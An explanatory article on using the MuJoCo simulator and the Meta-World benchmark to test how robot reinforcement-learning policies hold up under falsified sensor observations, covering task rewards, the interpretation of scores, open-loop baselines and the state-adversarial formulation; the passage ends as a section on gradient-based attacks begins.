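# Meta-World and MuJoCo as tests of the robustness of robot reinforcement-learning policies

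## What are MuJoCo and Meta-World?

MuJoCo is a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move when forces act on them and when they touch other things. Meta-World is a collection of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, and it runs on MuJoCo. Researchers use both to train robot controllers by reinforcement learning. Some then attack the trained controllers, for example by falsifying a sensor reading, and measure how much of the performance remains. Papers on the subject use "robustness" to mean this remaining performance. Neither MuJoCo nor Meta-World was designed for such tests.

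### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a *policy*, by trial and error. At each time step, the policy receives an *observation* of the world's *state*, often a list of positions and speeds, and picks an *action*. The world then moves to a new state, and a reward function assigns a number, the *reward*, to the step. An *episode* is a run from a starting position to a stopping point, and its *return* is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the policy to increase its average return.

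The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, a revision of the benchmark, set it out as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each transition, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives a probability for each action $a$ in state $s$, and training looks for the policy that maximises

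$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the average runs over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount makes distant rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its face value.

In this formula the policy receives the state itself, but a robot has only sensor readings, which an attacker can falsify. If an attacker changes the height reading of a hopping robot, for example, the policy chooses its action for the wrong height, while the simulator still computes the motion and the reward from the true height.

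### MuJoCo, the simulator

MuJoCo stands for "Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact". It came out of the Movement Control Laboratory at the University of Washington, and Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described it in a 2012 paper. The company Roboti sold it for years. The AI laboratory DeepMind bought it in October 2021 and made it free to use (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021, *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*). All of the source code was public by May 2022 (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022, *Open-sourcing MuJoCo*). Development continues, and release 3.14.0 appeared on 22 September 2026.

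A user describes a robot as a set of rigid parts, the joints between them and the motors that act on the joints. The simulator then advances in steps of a few thousandths of a second. At each step, it calculates the forces between touching surfaces, combines them with the forces from motors and gravity, and uses the current positions and velocities to compute where everything will be at the next step.

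Contact is the hard part to simulate. Real surfaces deform slightly when they meet, but MuJoCo, like other rigid-body simulators, leaves out that deformation. It finds the contact forces by solving a convex optimisation problem, which Tassa and colleagues emphasise because it guarantees a unique solution. Adjustable parameters make a contact softer, stiffer or more slippery. Tassa and colleagues contrast MuJoCo with simulators for games and films, which sometimes distort the physics to keep a scene stable, and point out that a learning agent quickly finds and exploits such distortions. This account comes from DeepMind, which had just bought MuJoCo, and a contact model without deformation remains an approximation, but exploitation is a real concern for anything that learns by trial and error.

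MuJoCo's most useful property for robustness tests is that it is deterministic. The same starting state and actions produce the same motion, as long as the software version stays the same. A researcher can therefore run a policy twice from the same starting state, once with an attack and once without, and attribute any difference to the attack and any randomness in the policy itself.

### The walking and running tasks

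MuJoCo simulates physics but does not set goals for the robot, so the results that attack studies report "on MuJoCo" usually come from a handful of separately defined tasks. These tasks came with Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016, and now come with its successor, Gymnasium, which the non-profit Farama Foundation maintains. The foundation's *MuJoCo* page lists eleven tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to getting a humanoid figure to stand up. Attack studies mostly use five of them, all of which require the robot to move forward. The figures below come from the foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages and apply to version 5 of the tasks, which the foundation recommends.

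| Task | Body | Numbers observed | Torques controlled | Simulated time per action | Early end of episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg, moves in a plane | 11 | 3 | 0.008 s | torso too low or too tilted |
| HalfCheetah | front and back leg, moves in a plane | 17 | 6 | 0.05 s | never |
| Walker2d | two legs, moves in a plane | 17 | 6 | 0.008 s | torso too low, too high or too tilted |
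| Ant | four legs, moves in three dimensions | 105 | 8 | 0.05 s | torso too low or too high |
| Humanoid | legs, arms and torso, moves in three dimensions | 348 | 17 | 0.015 s | torso too low or too high |

Hopper, the simplest to picture, has a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, joined in sequence by three hinges. The policy receives the torso's height and angle, the three hinge angles and six velocities. By default, Gymnasium leaves out the distance the robot has covered, so that the policy hops the same way wherever it is. Each action is three numbers between −1 and 1, which set the torques at the hinges. The simulator advances in steps of 0.002 seconds and holds each action for four steps, so the policy acts 125 times per simulated second. All five tasks stop after 1,000 actions, which is eight seconds of motion for Hopper and fifty for HalfCheetah.

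Walker2d is Hopper with a second leg. HalfCheetah has a rigid torso and head, and the policy controls its thighs, shins and feet. Unlike the others, its episode runs to the end even if the cheetah lands on its back.

The two three-dimensional robots, Ant and Humanoid, have far longer observations, mostly because these include more than positions and velocities. Ant's observation has 13 positions, 14 velocities and 78 numbers for the outside forces and torques on its body parts. Version 4 of the task left these forces out by default, so an "Ant" policy may observe 27 numbers or 105 depending on the version. In Humanoid, only 45 of the 348 numbers are positions and velocities of the joints and torso. The rest describe the mass and inertia of each part (130), the velocities of the parts (78), the forces from the motors (17) and the outside forces (78). An older edition of the Farama Foundation's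 *Humanoid* page gives 376 numbers, including 28 that were always zero and have since been removed.

Training algorithms have long been able to solve these tasks. *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5, reports that two widely used algorithms, TD3 and SAC, can solve even the most complex of them. The tasks are now much less interesting as tests of learning, but they remain useful for attack studies, which need a working policy before they can measure how it fails, because such policies are easy to obtain here.

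The DeepMind Control Suite, which Tassa and colleagues published in 2018, is a second family of tasks that runs on MuJoCo and can be confused with the first. It has its own walker, cheetah, hopper and humanoid, with their own body models and reward functions, so a score on the suite's walker doesn't measure the same thing as a score on Walker2d.

### Meta-World

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) designed Meta-World to test multi-task learning, in which one policy learns many tasks, and meta-learning, in which a policy trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Existing tests for meta-learning were narrow. In a typical one, a simulated robot had to run at a different speed, and that counted as a new task. For multi-task learning, many researchers used Atari games, which have so little in common that learning one hardly helps with another. Yu and colleagues wanted tasks that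 differ in kind but share a structure, so they gave a simulated Sawyer, an industrial arm from Rethink Robotics, 50 tasks to do at a table. Some, such as closing a door, only require pushing. Others require the arm to grasp an object and carry it, and a few, such as opening a drawer, combine the two.

All 50 Meta-World tasks run in MuJoCo. Results reported "on MuJoCo and Meta-World" therefore come from two sets of tasks but one physics engine, and any peculiarity in how that engine treats contact is present in both.

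The policy controls the arm less directly than it controls Hopper. The Farama Foundation's *Action Space* page lists four numbers, each between −1 and 1. Three move the hand along the x, y and z axes, and the fourth opens or closes the gripper. The simulator works out how the rest of the arm follows, so the policy doesn't set joint torques. When an attack makes Hopper fall, the episode ends. The arm doesn't have to balance, so an attack is more likely to make it reach for the wrong place while the episode continues.

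The observation has 39 numbers in every task, so that a single policy can in principle handle all 50. McLean and colleagues give the layout. One moment in time takes 18 numbers:

- the position of the hand (3) and how far open the gripper is (1);
- the position of the first object (3) and its orientation (4);
- the position of the second object (3) and its orientation (4).

The orientation takes four numbers because it is a quaternion, a standard code for rotations in three dimensions. The observation joins the 18 numbers for the present step to the 18 for the previous step and adds the position of the goal, so

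$$2 \times (3 + 1 + 3 + 4 + 3 + 4) + 3 = 39.$$

Unlike in the walking tasks, the observation doesn't include velocities, but the policy can infer them from the change between the two steps. If a task has only one object, the second object's values are set to zero, so 14 of the 39 numbers are constant.

Yu and colleagues grouped the tasks into sets for different kinds of experiment. The letters MT stand for multi-task and ML for meta-learning.

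| Set | Training | Evaluation | What the policy receives about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT1 | one task, 50 placements of object and goal | the same | position of the goal |
| MT10 | 10 tasks | the same 10 | label of the task and position of the goal |
| MT50 | all 50 tasks | the same 50 | label of the task and position of the goal |
| ML1 | one task, 50 placements | new placements in that task | no goal position |
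| ML10 | 10 tasks | 5 other tasks | neither label nor goal position |
| ML45 | 45 tasks | 5 other tasks | neither label nor goal position |

The ten tasks of MT10, according to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* page, are reach, push, pick and place, open a door, open a drawer, close a drawer, press a button from above, insert a peg from the side, open a window and open a box. Yu and colleagues list the same tasks in their text, but their results chart shows closing a window instead of opening a box. In 2025 McLean and colleagues rebuilt the software, added two sets of intermediate size, MT25 and ML25, and made both of its historical reward functions, V1 and V2, available again.

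In the original Meta-World paper, Yu and colleagues fixed the positions of objects and goals in MT10 and MT50 to concentrate on learning distinct skills "rather than generalization and robustness". "Fixed" seems to mean 50 set placements per task rather than one, since they count 500 training tasks in MT10 and 2,500 in MT50, and McLean and colleagues evaluate each task once for each of 50 goal locations. Either way, the policy is evaluated on placements it trained on, with accurate sensors and no interference. A high success rate (the share of episodes in which the arm completes its task) on MT50 is evidence of broad skill, but not of how the policy behaves under attack.

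The multi-task sets are also awkward for testing attacks. Yu and colleagues checked that existing algorithms could learn each task on its own, but their best multi-task policies succeeded in 68.3% of cases on MT10 and only 38.5% on MT50. Though later methods do better, an attack can't lower the success rate as much if the policy already fails in half its episodes. A researcher who wants to see an attack's effect clearly therefore has good reason to start with a policy that has mastered one task.

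### How a robustness test works

The researcher first trains a policy, then freezes its parameters and runs it for many episodes from varied starting positions. The average score is its *clean performance*, the baseline for later comparisons.

The next step is to choose a *threat model*, which defines what the attacker may see, what it may change and by how much, and what its goal is. In one threat model, the attacker might read all the policy's internal parameters and slightly alter every observation to make the return as low as possible. In another, the attacker might have no access to the parameters and try to steer the arm to a particular wrong place. An attack with access to the parameters is a *white-box* attack, and one without it is a *black-box* attack.

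The "by how much" is usually a single number, the *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$. If $s_t$ is the true observation at step $t$ and $\hat{s}_t$ the false one that the attacker puts in its place, the most common rule is

$$|\hat{s}_{t,i} - s_{t,i}| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every number } i \text{ in the observation.}$$

In Hopper, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and no rescaling of the observation, the torso starts at a height of about 1.25 metres, which the attacker can report as anything from 1.15 to 1.35. The attacker can also shift the reported torso angle by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, which is a large change because the episode ends once the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians. The same 0.1 shift in the speed of a fast-moving joint would hardly matter. A single budget for metres, radians and radians per second therefore makes sense only after the researcher has put the measurements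 on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its typical spread. Readers need to know that scale to understand what the budget permits.

The length of the observation also matters. The limit applies to each number separately, so at the same $\epsilon$ an attacker can falsify 11 readings in Hopper and 348 in Humanoid. Some of those readings may never have varied in training, such as the 14 placeholder zeros in a one-object Meta-World task. A zero input gives the weights attached to it no training signal, so in a policy trained only on that task, those weights stay at roughly their random initial values. If the threat model lets the attacker alter the placeholders, the false numbers pass through these untrained weights. A threat model that protects the placeholders describes a weaker attacker, even at the same $\epsilon$.

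Once the threat model is settled, the researcher builds the attack, runs it against the frozen policy and compares the scores with and without it. A study of a defence also does this for a second policy, trained to resist attacks. Suppose the ordinary policy averages a return of 3,000 on Hopper and drops to 500 under attack, while the defended one averages 2,800 and drops to 2,000. The defence has lowered the clean return by 200 and raised the return under this attack by 1,500. The 2,000 needs more careful interpretation than the 2,800 because it depends on the strength of the attack. A stronger attack with the same budget might have reduced the defended policy's return to 900, and testing a particular attack can't rule that out. A score under attack is therefore an upper limit on the policy's worst-case score, and stronger attacks bring that limit closer to the worst case.

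## What does a score on these tasks measure?

The return on a walking task combines forward movement with other terms, so a robot that stands still can collect a good part of it. Meta-World's success rate is easier to interpret, but it depends on a distance threshold and on when in the episode the researcher checks for success. A policy under attack can therefore appear robust when the robot has stopped doing its task, or appear to fail when the robot is still doing it.

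### The terms of the reward

With the default settings that the Farama Foundation documents, Hopper's reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1} - x_t}{0.008} - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + a_2^2 + a_3^2).$$

The 1 is a bonus for not having fallen. The fraction is the torso's forward speed in metres per second, calculated by dividing the distance it has moved forward since the last action by the 0.008 seconds between actions. The last term is a penalty for effort, computed from the three torques. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step. A Hopper that travels at 2 metres per second therefore receives a reward of almost exactly 3 per step. Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, it travels 16 metres and its return is about 3,000.

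The other walking tasks use the same terms with different weights. The table gives the defaults for version 5 and also includes Swimmer, a chain of three links that pushes itself through a viscous fluid. The effort column gives the penalty for running every motor at its limit.

| Task | Bonus per step | Weight of forward speed | Highest effort cost per step | Episode ends if | Bonus over 1,000 steps |
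|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.003 | torso at or below 0.7 m, or tilted by 0.2 rad | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.006 | torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by 1 rad | 1,000 |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 4 | torso outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1,000 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.27 | torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | 5,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | never | 0 |
| Swimmer | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 | never | 0 |

The rewards for Ant and Humanoid also include a small penalty for hard contact with the ground. For Ant, the penalty is at most 0.039 per step because Gymnasium limits each of the 78 force readings to between −1 and 1 before squaring them.

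The penalty for effort hardly affects the return in Hopper, but it can dominate in Ant. An Ant that drives all eight motors at full force loses 4 per step, so even with its survival bonus of 1 it would have to run at 3 metres per second to break even. An attack that makes it thrash can therefore push its return below zero without knocking it over.

The rules for what counts as a fall also differ between robots. Hopper's episode ends at a tilt of about 11 degrees, while the Farama Foundation's Walker2d can lean by 57. In the foundation's Ant, the rule depends on the torso's height but not its orientation, so an Ant that has rolled onto its back keeps collecting the bonus as long as its torso stays between 0.2 and 1.0 metres.

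None of these tasks deducts points for a fall, but when a fall ends the episode, the robot loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. An attacker who wants the lowest possible return on Hopper should therefore try to tip the robot over as early as possible. This doesn't work on HalfCheetah or, according to the Farama Foundation's *Swimmer* page, on Swimmer, because a fall doesn't end the episode in either task. There the attacker does best by making the robot move backwards, which makes the speed term negative. A HalfCheetah that runs backwards at 1 metre per second for a whole episode scores about −1,000 or lower.

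### What a standing robot scores

A Hopper that balances on its foot for all 1,000 steps without going anywhere gets a return of about 1,000, because it collects the bonus at every step and loses at most 3 points for effort. That is about a quarter of 3,800, Gymnasium's threshold for solving the task. Reaching the threshold requires an average speed of about 2.8 metres per second.

The bonus for staying upright makes up a much larger share of the return in Humanoid, where the Farama Foundation sets it at 5 per step. A humanoid that stays upright for a full episode without walking collects 5,000, minus a penalty of at most 272 for effort. Walking at 1 metre per second adds 1,250. An attack that stopped this humanoid from walking but left it standing would lower its return from about 6,250 to about 5,000. The policy would no longer walk, but it would appear in a results table to keep 80% of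 its performance under attack.

An attacked return is also ambiguous about how the policy failed. A Hopper can reach 1,000 by standing for the full eight seconds. It can also get there by hopping at 2.8 metres per second and falling after 263 steps, or about two seconds. A robot that stops safely and a robot that crashes at speed are very different outcomes for anyone who would use the policy, and the return doesn't separate them. The length of the episode does. If an episode lasts $L$ steps and its return is $R$, the average speed of a Hopper or Walker2d is approximately

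$$\bar{v} \approx \frac{R}{L} - 1,$$

because effort costs next to nothing in these two tasks. A study that reports episode lengths next to returns lets readers do this calculation, while one that reports only the average return doesn't.

Returns below the standing score are easier to interpret. A Hopper that stays up for the whole episode and doesn't drift backwards can't score much less than 1,000, so an average of 500 under attack means that the robot fell in many episodes or went backwards. Returns above 1,000 are harder to interpret, because a defence might raise the return under attack by training the policy to keep its balance under false readings, or by making it so cautious that it barely moves. The clean return helps to tell these apart, since an overly cautious policy usually loses return without an attack too. This check is weak on Humanoid, where such a policy loses very little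 return.

For the same reason, a given percentage drop in return under attack can mean different things on different tasks. Losing half of a return of 4,000 on HalfCheetah means running at about half the speed. On Hopper, the same loss can mean slowing from 3 metres per second to 1 without falling, or falling halfway through the episode.

### Return and success in Meta-World

Meta-World has no bonus for staying upright, because the arm can't fall. Its V2 rewards, which McLean and colleagues describe, run from about 0 to 10 per step and reach 10 when the arm has solved the task. Most of that range covers partial progress. Each task has a set of conditions, such as "the gripper holds the object" and "the object is at the goal". A condition has the value 1 when it is met, and otherwise a value between 0 and 1 that grows as the arm gets closer to meeting it.

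When several conditions must hold together, the reward function combines them with the Hamacher product, a smooth version of "and":

$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a + b - ab}.$$

It then multiplies the result by 10. If one condition holds fully, $a = 1$ and the formula reduces to $b$, so the condition that the arm has already met no longer affects the reward. If both are half met, the result is 1/3 and the reward 3.3. (The rewards of individual tasks are more complicated than this sketch.)

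An arm that grasps the object and carries it part of the way, so that the second condition stays at 0.5, earns 5 per step for as long as it holds the object there. Over 500 steps at that level it would collect 2,500, half of the maximum, with a success rate of zero. An arm that fumbles for 400 steps at 1 per step and then completes the task, earning 10 per step for the last 100, has a return of 1,400 and a success rate of 100%. Ranking by return therefore puts the arm that never finishes the task far ahead of the one that does.

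This gap between return and success can mislead in both directions when someone attacks the policy. An attack that halves the return may have stopped the arm from ever finishing, or may only have slowed it down. Yu and colleagues saw the general problem when they designed the benchmark. Because the reward doesn't directly show how successful a policy is, they gave each task a separate success criterion, usually that the object ends up within a small distance of its goal, for instance

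$$\lVert o - g \rVert_2 < 5\text{ cm},$$

where $o$ is the position of the object and $g$ that of the goal. The older V1 rewards were worse in this respect. McLean and colleagues report that on some tasks, optimising the V1 reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. With V2, PPO, a standard training algorithm, reaches about 90% success on at least 45 of the 50 tasks after 20 million steps. That is good evidence that a policy trained to a high V2 return usually succeeds. It doesn't carry over to a policy under attack, which may spend its time in exactly the half-finished states where the two measures part.

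The success rate counts a near miss as a complete failure. A policy that always leaves the object 4 centimetres from the goal scores 100%, but if an attack shifts every placement outwards by 2 centimetres, the score falls to zero. The same shift would not change the score of a policy that normally places the object within 1 centimetre of the goal. So a steep drop in success under a small perturbation budget may be due to a large change in behaviour, or to a policy that had little margin to begin with. The final distance to the goal would show which, and it is easy to record.

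It also matters when the researcher checks the criterion. If $c_t$ is 1 when the object is within the threshold at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, an evaluation over $T$ steps could use either

$$\text{success}_{\text{any}} = \max_{t \le T} c_t \quad\text{or}\quad \text{success}_{\text{last}} = c_T.$$

A success rate that counts an object at its goal on any step can never be lower than one that counts only the last step, because an object that is at the goal on the last step was there at some step. McLean and colleagues define the benchmark's metric as the mean success rate across all evaluation tasks, which is compatible with both rules. Without an attack, the choice of rule may matter little for a policy that reaches the goal and stays there, but under attack it can decide the result. If an attacker makes the arm push a block to its goal and then knock it away, the episode counts as a success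 under the any-step rule and a failure under the last-step rule. Comparing attacked success rates from two papers is therefore unsafe if either paper doesn't state its rule.

Yu and colleagues report average *maximum* success rates for Meta-World's multi-task sets, apparently averaging the best rate that each task reached at any point in training. If so, their 68.3% on MT10 would be higher than the success rate of any single policy that a researcher could freeze and attack.

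### Linear policies and open-loop oscillators

A policy can also get a fair score on the walking tasks while using its observations very crudely or not at all, which affects robustness results.

A linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations, $a = Ms$, where $M$ is a table of weights. For Hopper, $M$ has 3 × 11 = 33 weights, while a typical neural network has many thousands. Rajeswaran and colleagues proposed such simple policies for continuous control in 2017. In 2018, Mania and colleagues introduced Augmented Random Search (ARS), which trains linear policies by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that raise the return.

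Linear policies are convenient for thinking about attacks because their sensitivity can be calculated exactly. With a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ on each reading, the most that an attacker can change torque $i$, before Gymnasium's limits on the torques apply, is

$$\max |\Delta a_i| = \epsilon \sum_j |M_{ij}|,$$

which the attacker achieves by shifting every reading by $\epsilon$ in the direction that its weight favours. Large weights thus mean a vulnerable policy, and a policy whose weights are all zero can't be attacked through its observations.

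Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built a policy of this last kind. It is "open-loop", meaning that it sends out a fixed pattern of movement and never looks at the robot's state. Each joint $i$ follows an oscillator,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the desired joint angle, $a_i$ the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre and $\varphi_i$ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, and all joints share these two speeds. An optimiser picks the numbers by running episodes and comparing their returns. Going by the ranges that Raffin and colleagues search, there are seven numbers to set for Hopper and three for Swimmer.

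The comparison covers the oscillators, ARS, and three algorithms that train neural networks (SAC, PPO and DDPG). Each method had one million steps of training and ten separate runs per task, on version 4 of the tasks. The table gives the average returns, with the full-episode bonus added for reference.

| Task | Bonus alone | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS (linear) | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
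|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,000 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 1,000 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 0 | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

PPO has the same average and the same standard error (312) on Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error. Raffin and colleagues removed the survival bonus for ARS, to match the original work. If the reported scores also leave out the bonus, ARS's linear policies did up to 1,000 points better on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d than the table shows.

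Raffin and colleagues call the performance of the oscillators "respectable" across all five tasks. Judging by the bonus column, this seems too generous for Ant and Hopper. On Ant, the oscillators earned only 235 more than an Ant that stands still for the full episode. The simplified versions did about the same, with all four variants scoring between 1,167 and 1,239. On Hopper, the simplified versions scored between 785 and 986, below the score for standing still.

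The results on HalfCheetah and Swimmer are much stronger evidence, because neither task gives a bonus. An average score of 2,400 on HalfCheetah requires running at 2.4 metres per second or more. On Swimmer, the oscillators beat every other method. They scored 356, just under the threshold of 360 that the Farama Foundation's *medium v0* page, which describes a set of Swimmer recordings, gives for version 5. Tripling the training budget helped them a lot on every task except Swimmer, so part of their gap to SAC came from the limited search. A blind rhythm is enough to get these robots moving, but SAC stayed far ahead on the other four tasks even with the larger budget.

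The oscillators are a useful reference point for robustness studies because they never read the observation, so an attacker who falsifies it can't lower their return at any budget. A defended HalfCheetah policy that scores less than 2,400 under such an attack does worse than a few sine waves. A flat curve of return against attack budget may come from a policy that has learned to cope with false readings, or from one that mostly ignores its sensors.

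However, the oscillators output joint angles, and a separate controller turns these into torques by comparing them with the robot's actual joint angles and speeds. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one. An attacker who could falsify the controller's readings would still disrupt the movement.

Raffin and colleagues also tested the effect of a faulty sensor. They added random noise to the first number in the observation (the torso height in most of these tasks), or fixed it at zero or 5. SAC's performance fell quickly. ARS and PPO held up best among the learned policies but also got worse, while the oscillators were unaffected. They then trained SAC with noise on that number, and the new policy coped much better. They conclude that the first number isn't needed for a good score, and that ordinary SAC had come to depend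 on it unnecessarily. The experiment covers only one sensor and random faults rather than deliberate attacks, and the retrained policy was tested on the same sensor that was noisy in training. But it suggests that some of the gain from training with perturbed observations may come from learning to disregard inputs.

Unlike false observations, pushes lowered the oscillators' performance. Raffin and colleagues applied forces of 5 newtons in random directions, with a 5% chance at each step, or about 50 pushes per episode. Ant weighs only 0.91 kilograms, according to the Farama Foundation, so each push was more than half its weight. The oscillators can't detect that they are off balance or recover from a fall. A policy can therefore be perfectly robust to false observations but vulnerable to physical force, and a study that tests only one of these can't support a claim about the other.

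## How are attacks on a policy's observations tested in MuJoCo?

Most attack studies on the walking tasks alter only the policy's observations, not the robot, the ground or the motors. The methods range from random noise to attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and their effects differ widely. With the same perturbation budget, one undefended Hopper policy averaged a return of 2,101 under random noise and 160 under the strongest attack.

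### The state-adversarial model

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave this kind of test its standard form, the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*. It adds one element to the ordinary Markov decision process: a set $B(s)$ of the false observations that an attacker may substitute for the true state $s$. The attacker is a function $h$ that picks one of them. Each step then runs

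$$\hat{s}_t = h(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

so the physics and the reward still follow the true state.

In MuJoCo tests, $B(s)$ is usually the box that the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ allows around the true state. The attacker may change every reading by up to $\epsilon$ at every step.

The same paper gives a small example of how far an attack can lower a policy's return. It has three states and two actions. The correct action is action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. Choosing correctly gives a reward of 1, and choosing wrongly gives nothing. A policy that always chooses correctly has a discounted return of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$. If the attacker can report any state as any other, it can report state 1 as state 2 and the other two as state 1. The policy then always chooses the wrong action, and its return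 is zero. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability has an expected return of 50 with or without the attacker. Like the open-loop oscillators of Raffin and colleagues, it is robust because it ignores the observation.

### Why the best attack is itself a reinforcement-learning problem

Once the researcher has frozen the policy, the attacker faces a single system made up of the policy and the simulator. The attacker feeds in a false observation, the robot moves, and a reward comes out. The next state depends only on the present state and the observation that the attacker chose, which is the defining property of a Markov decision process. Zhang and colleagues prove this equivalence. In the attacker's problem, the states are the same as before, the "actions" are the false observations in $B(s)$, the reward is the negative of the robot's reward, and the transitions are

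$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The ordinary theory of reinforcement learning therefore applies to the attacker. Under the usual mathematical conditions a best attack exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. The worst-case value of a state, meaning the discounted return that remains under the best attack, satisfies

$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\min}(s')\big].$$

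The $V_{\min}(s')$ on the right is the value of the next state if the attack continues, so the best attack involves planning. For example, an attacker might make Hopper lean a little further forward with each hop. The robot loses almost no reward at first and may even speed up, but it ends up in a posture where one more false reading makes it fall. An attacker who considers only the damage done in the current step would miss this strategy.

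*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, illustrates the point on a grid with a goal and several traps. The agent uses a table of the best move for each square instead of a neural network, and it reaches the goal easily. The attacker is allowed to report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. By solving the attacker's decision problem, Zhang and colleagues found a pattern of false reports that repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. The weakness lies in the policy itself, which is optimal when its observations are true, rather than in the sensitivity to small input changes that neural networks are known for.

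On a small grid, a computer can solve the equation for $V_{\min}$ exactly. Hopper has 11 continuous readings, so an exact solution is out of reach, and theory gives no useful guarantee in its place. The 2020 paper does contain a bound on the damage:

$$\text{loss} \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. $D$ is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the true and the false observation, in the worst case. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$. But a discounted return always lies between $-100$ and $+100$ times $R_{\max}$, so no attack can cost more than 200 times $R_{\max}$ in any case. The bound is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01, that is, if the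 attack hardly changes the policy's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the dynamics are too complex. This leaves researchers to build the strongest attack they can and measure what remains.

### What the budget permits

Because one $\epsilon$ has to serve for lengths, angles and speeds alike, Zhang and colleagues apply the limit to normalised observations in the MuJoCo tests of the 2020 paper. The usual method in implementations of PPO, the training algorithm behind most of these policies, is to keep a running mean $m_i$ and a running standard deviation $d_i$ for each reading and to feed the policy

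$$z_i = \frac{s_i - m_i}{d_i}.$$

A shift of $\epsilon$ in $z_i$ is then a shift of $\epsilon d_i$ in physical units. An attacker with $\epsilon = 0.075$ can move every reading by 7.5% of its typical spread.

The 2020 paper uses a perturbation budget of 0.05 standard deviations for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and Humanoid, and 0.2 for Ant. Later tests by some of the same researchers lower Ant's budget to 0.15 and add HalfCheetah, also at 0.15. Two simpler tasks have much larger budgets. Balancing a pole on a cart has 0.3, and Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, has 1.5. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations can turn an average reading into a rather unusual one, so "small" is a poor description of Reacher's perturbations.

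Converting these budgets into physical units requires each quantity's standard deviation, and the rules for ending an episode limit some of these standard deviations. A quantity that stays between two limits can't have a standard deviation of more than half the distance between them. Hopper's torso stays within 0.2 radians of upright until the episode ends, so the standard deviation of its angle is at most about 0.2 radians. With $\epsilon = 0.075$, the attacker can therefore falsify the angle by at most 0.015 radians, less than one degree. Walker2d's torso height stays between 0.8 and 2.0 metres, so by the same reasoning its budget allows a shift of at most 3 centimetres. The real limits are probably much tighter, since a robot that walks well keeps its torso fairly steady. The speeds have no such limit. If a joint's speed had a standard deviation of 2 radians per second, a figure chosen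 only for illustration, the attacker could misreport it by 0.15 radians per second.

Readings that never change, such as the 28 constant zeros in the older Humanoid task used in the 2020 tests, remain a problem after rescaling. Their spread is zero, so the permitted shift in physical units is also zero. But an attacker who works on the rescaled numbers can still shift the neural network's input by $\epsilon$.

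### Attacks that look one step ahead

The earliest attacks on trained policies came from image classification. Huang, Papernot and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) that tiny changes to the screen could badly damage policies that play Atari games. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sets

$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s)\big).$$

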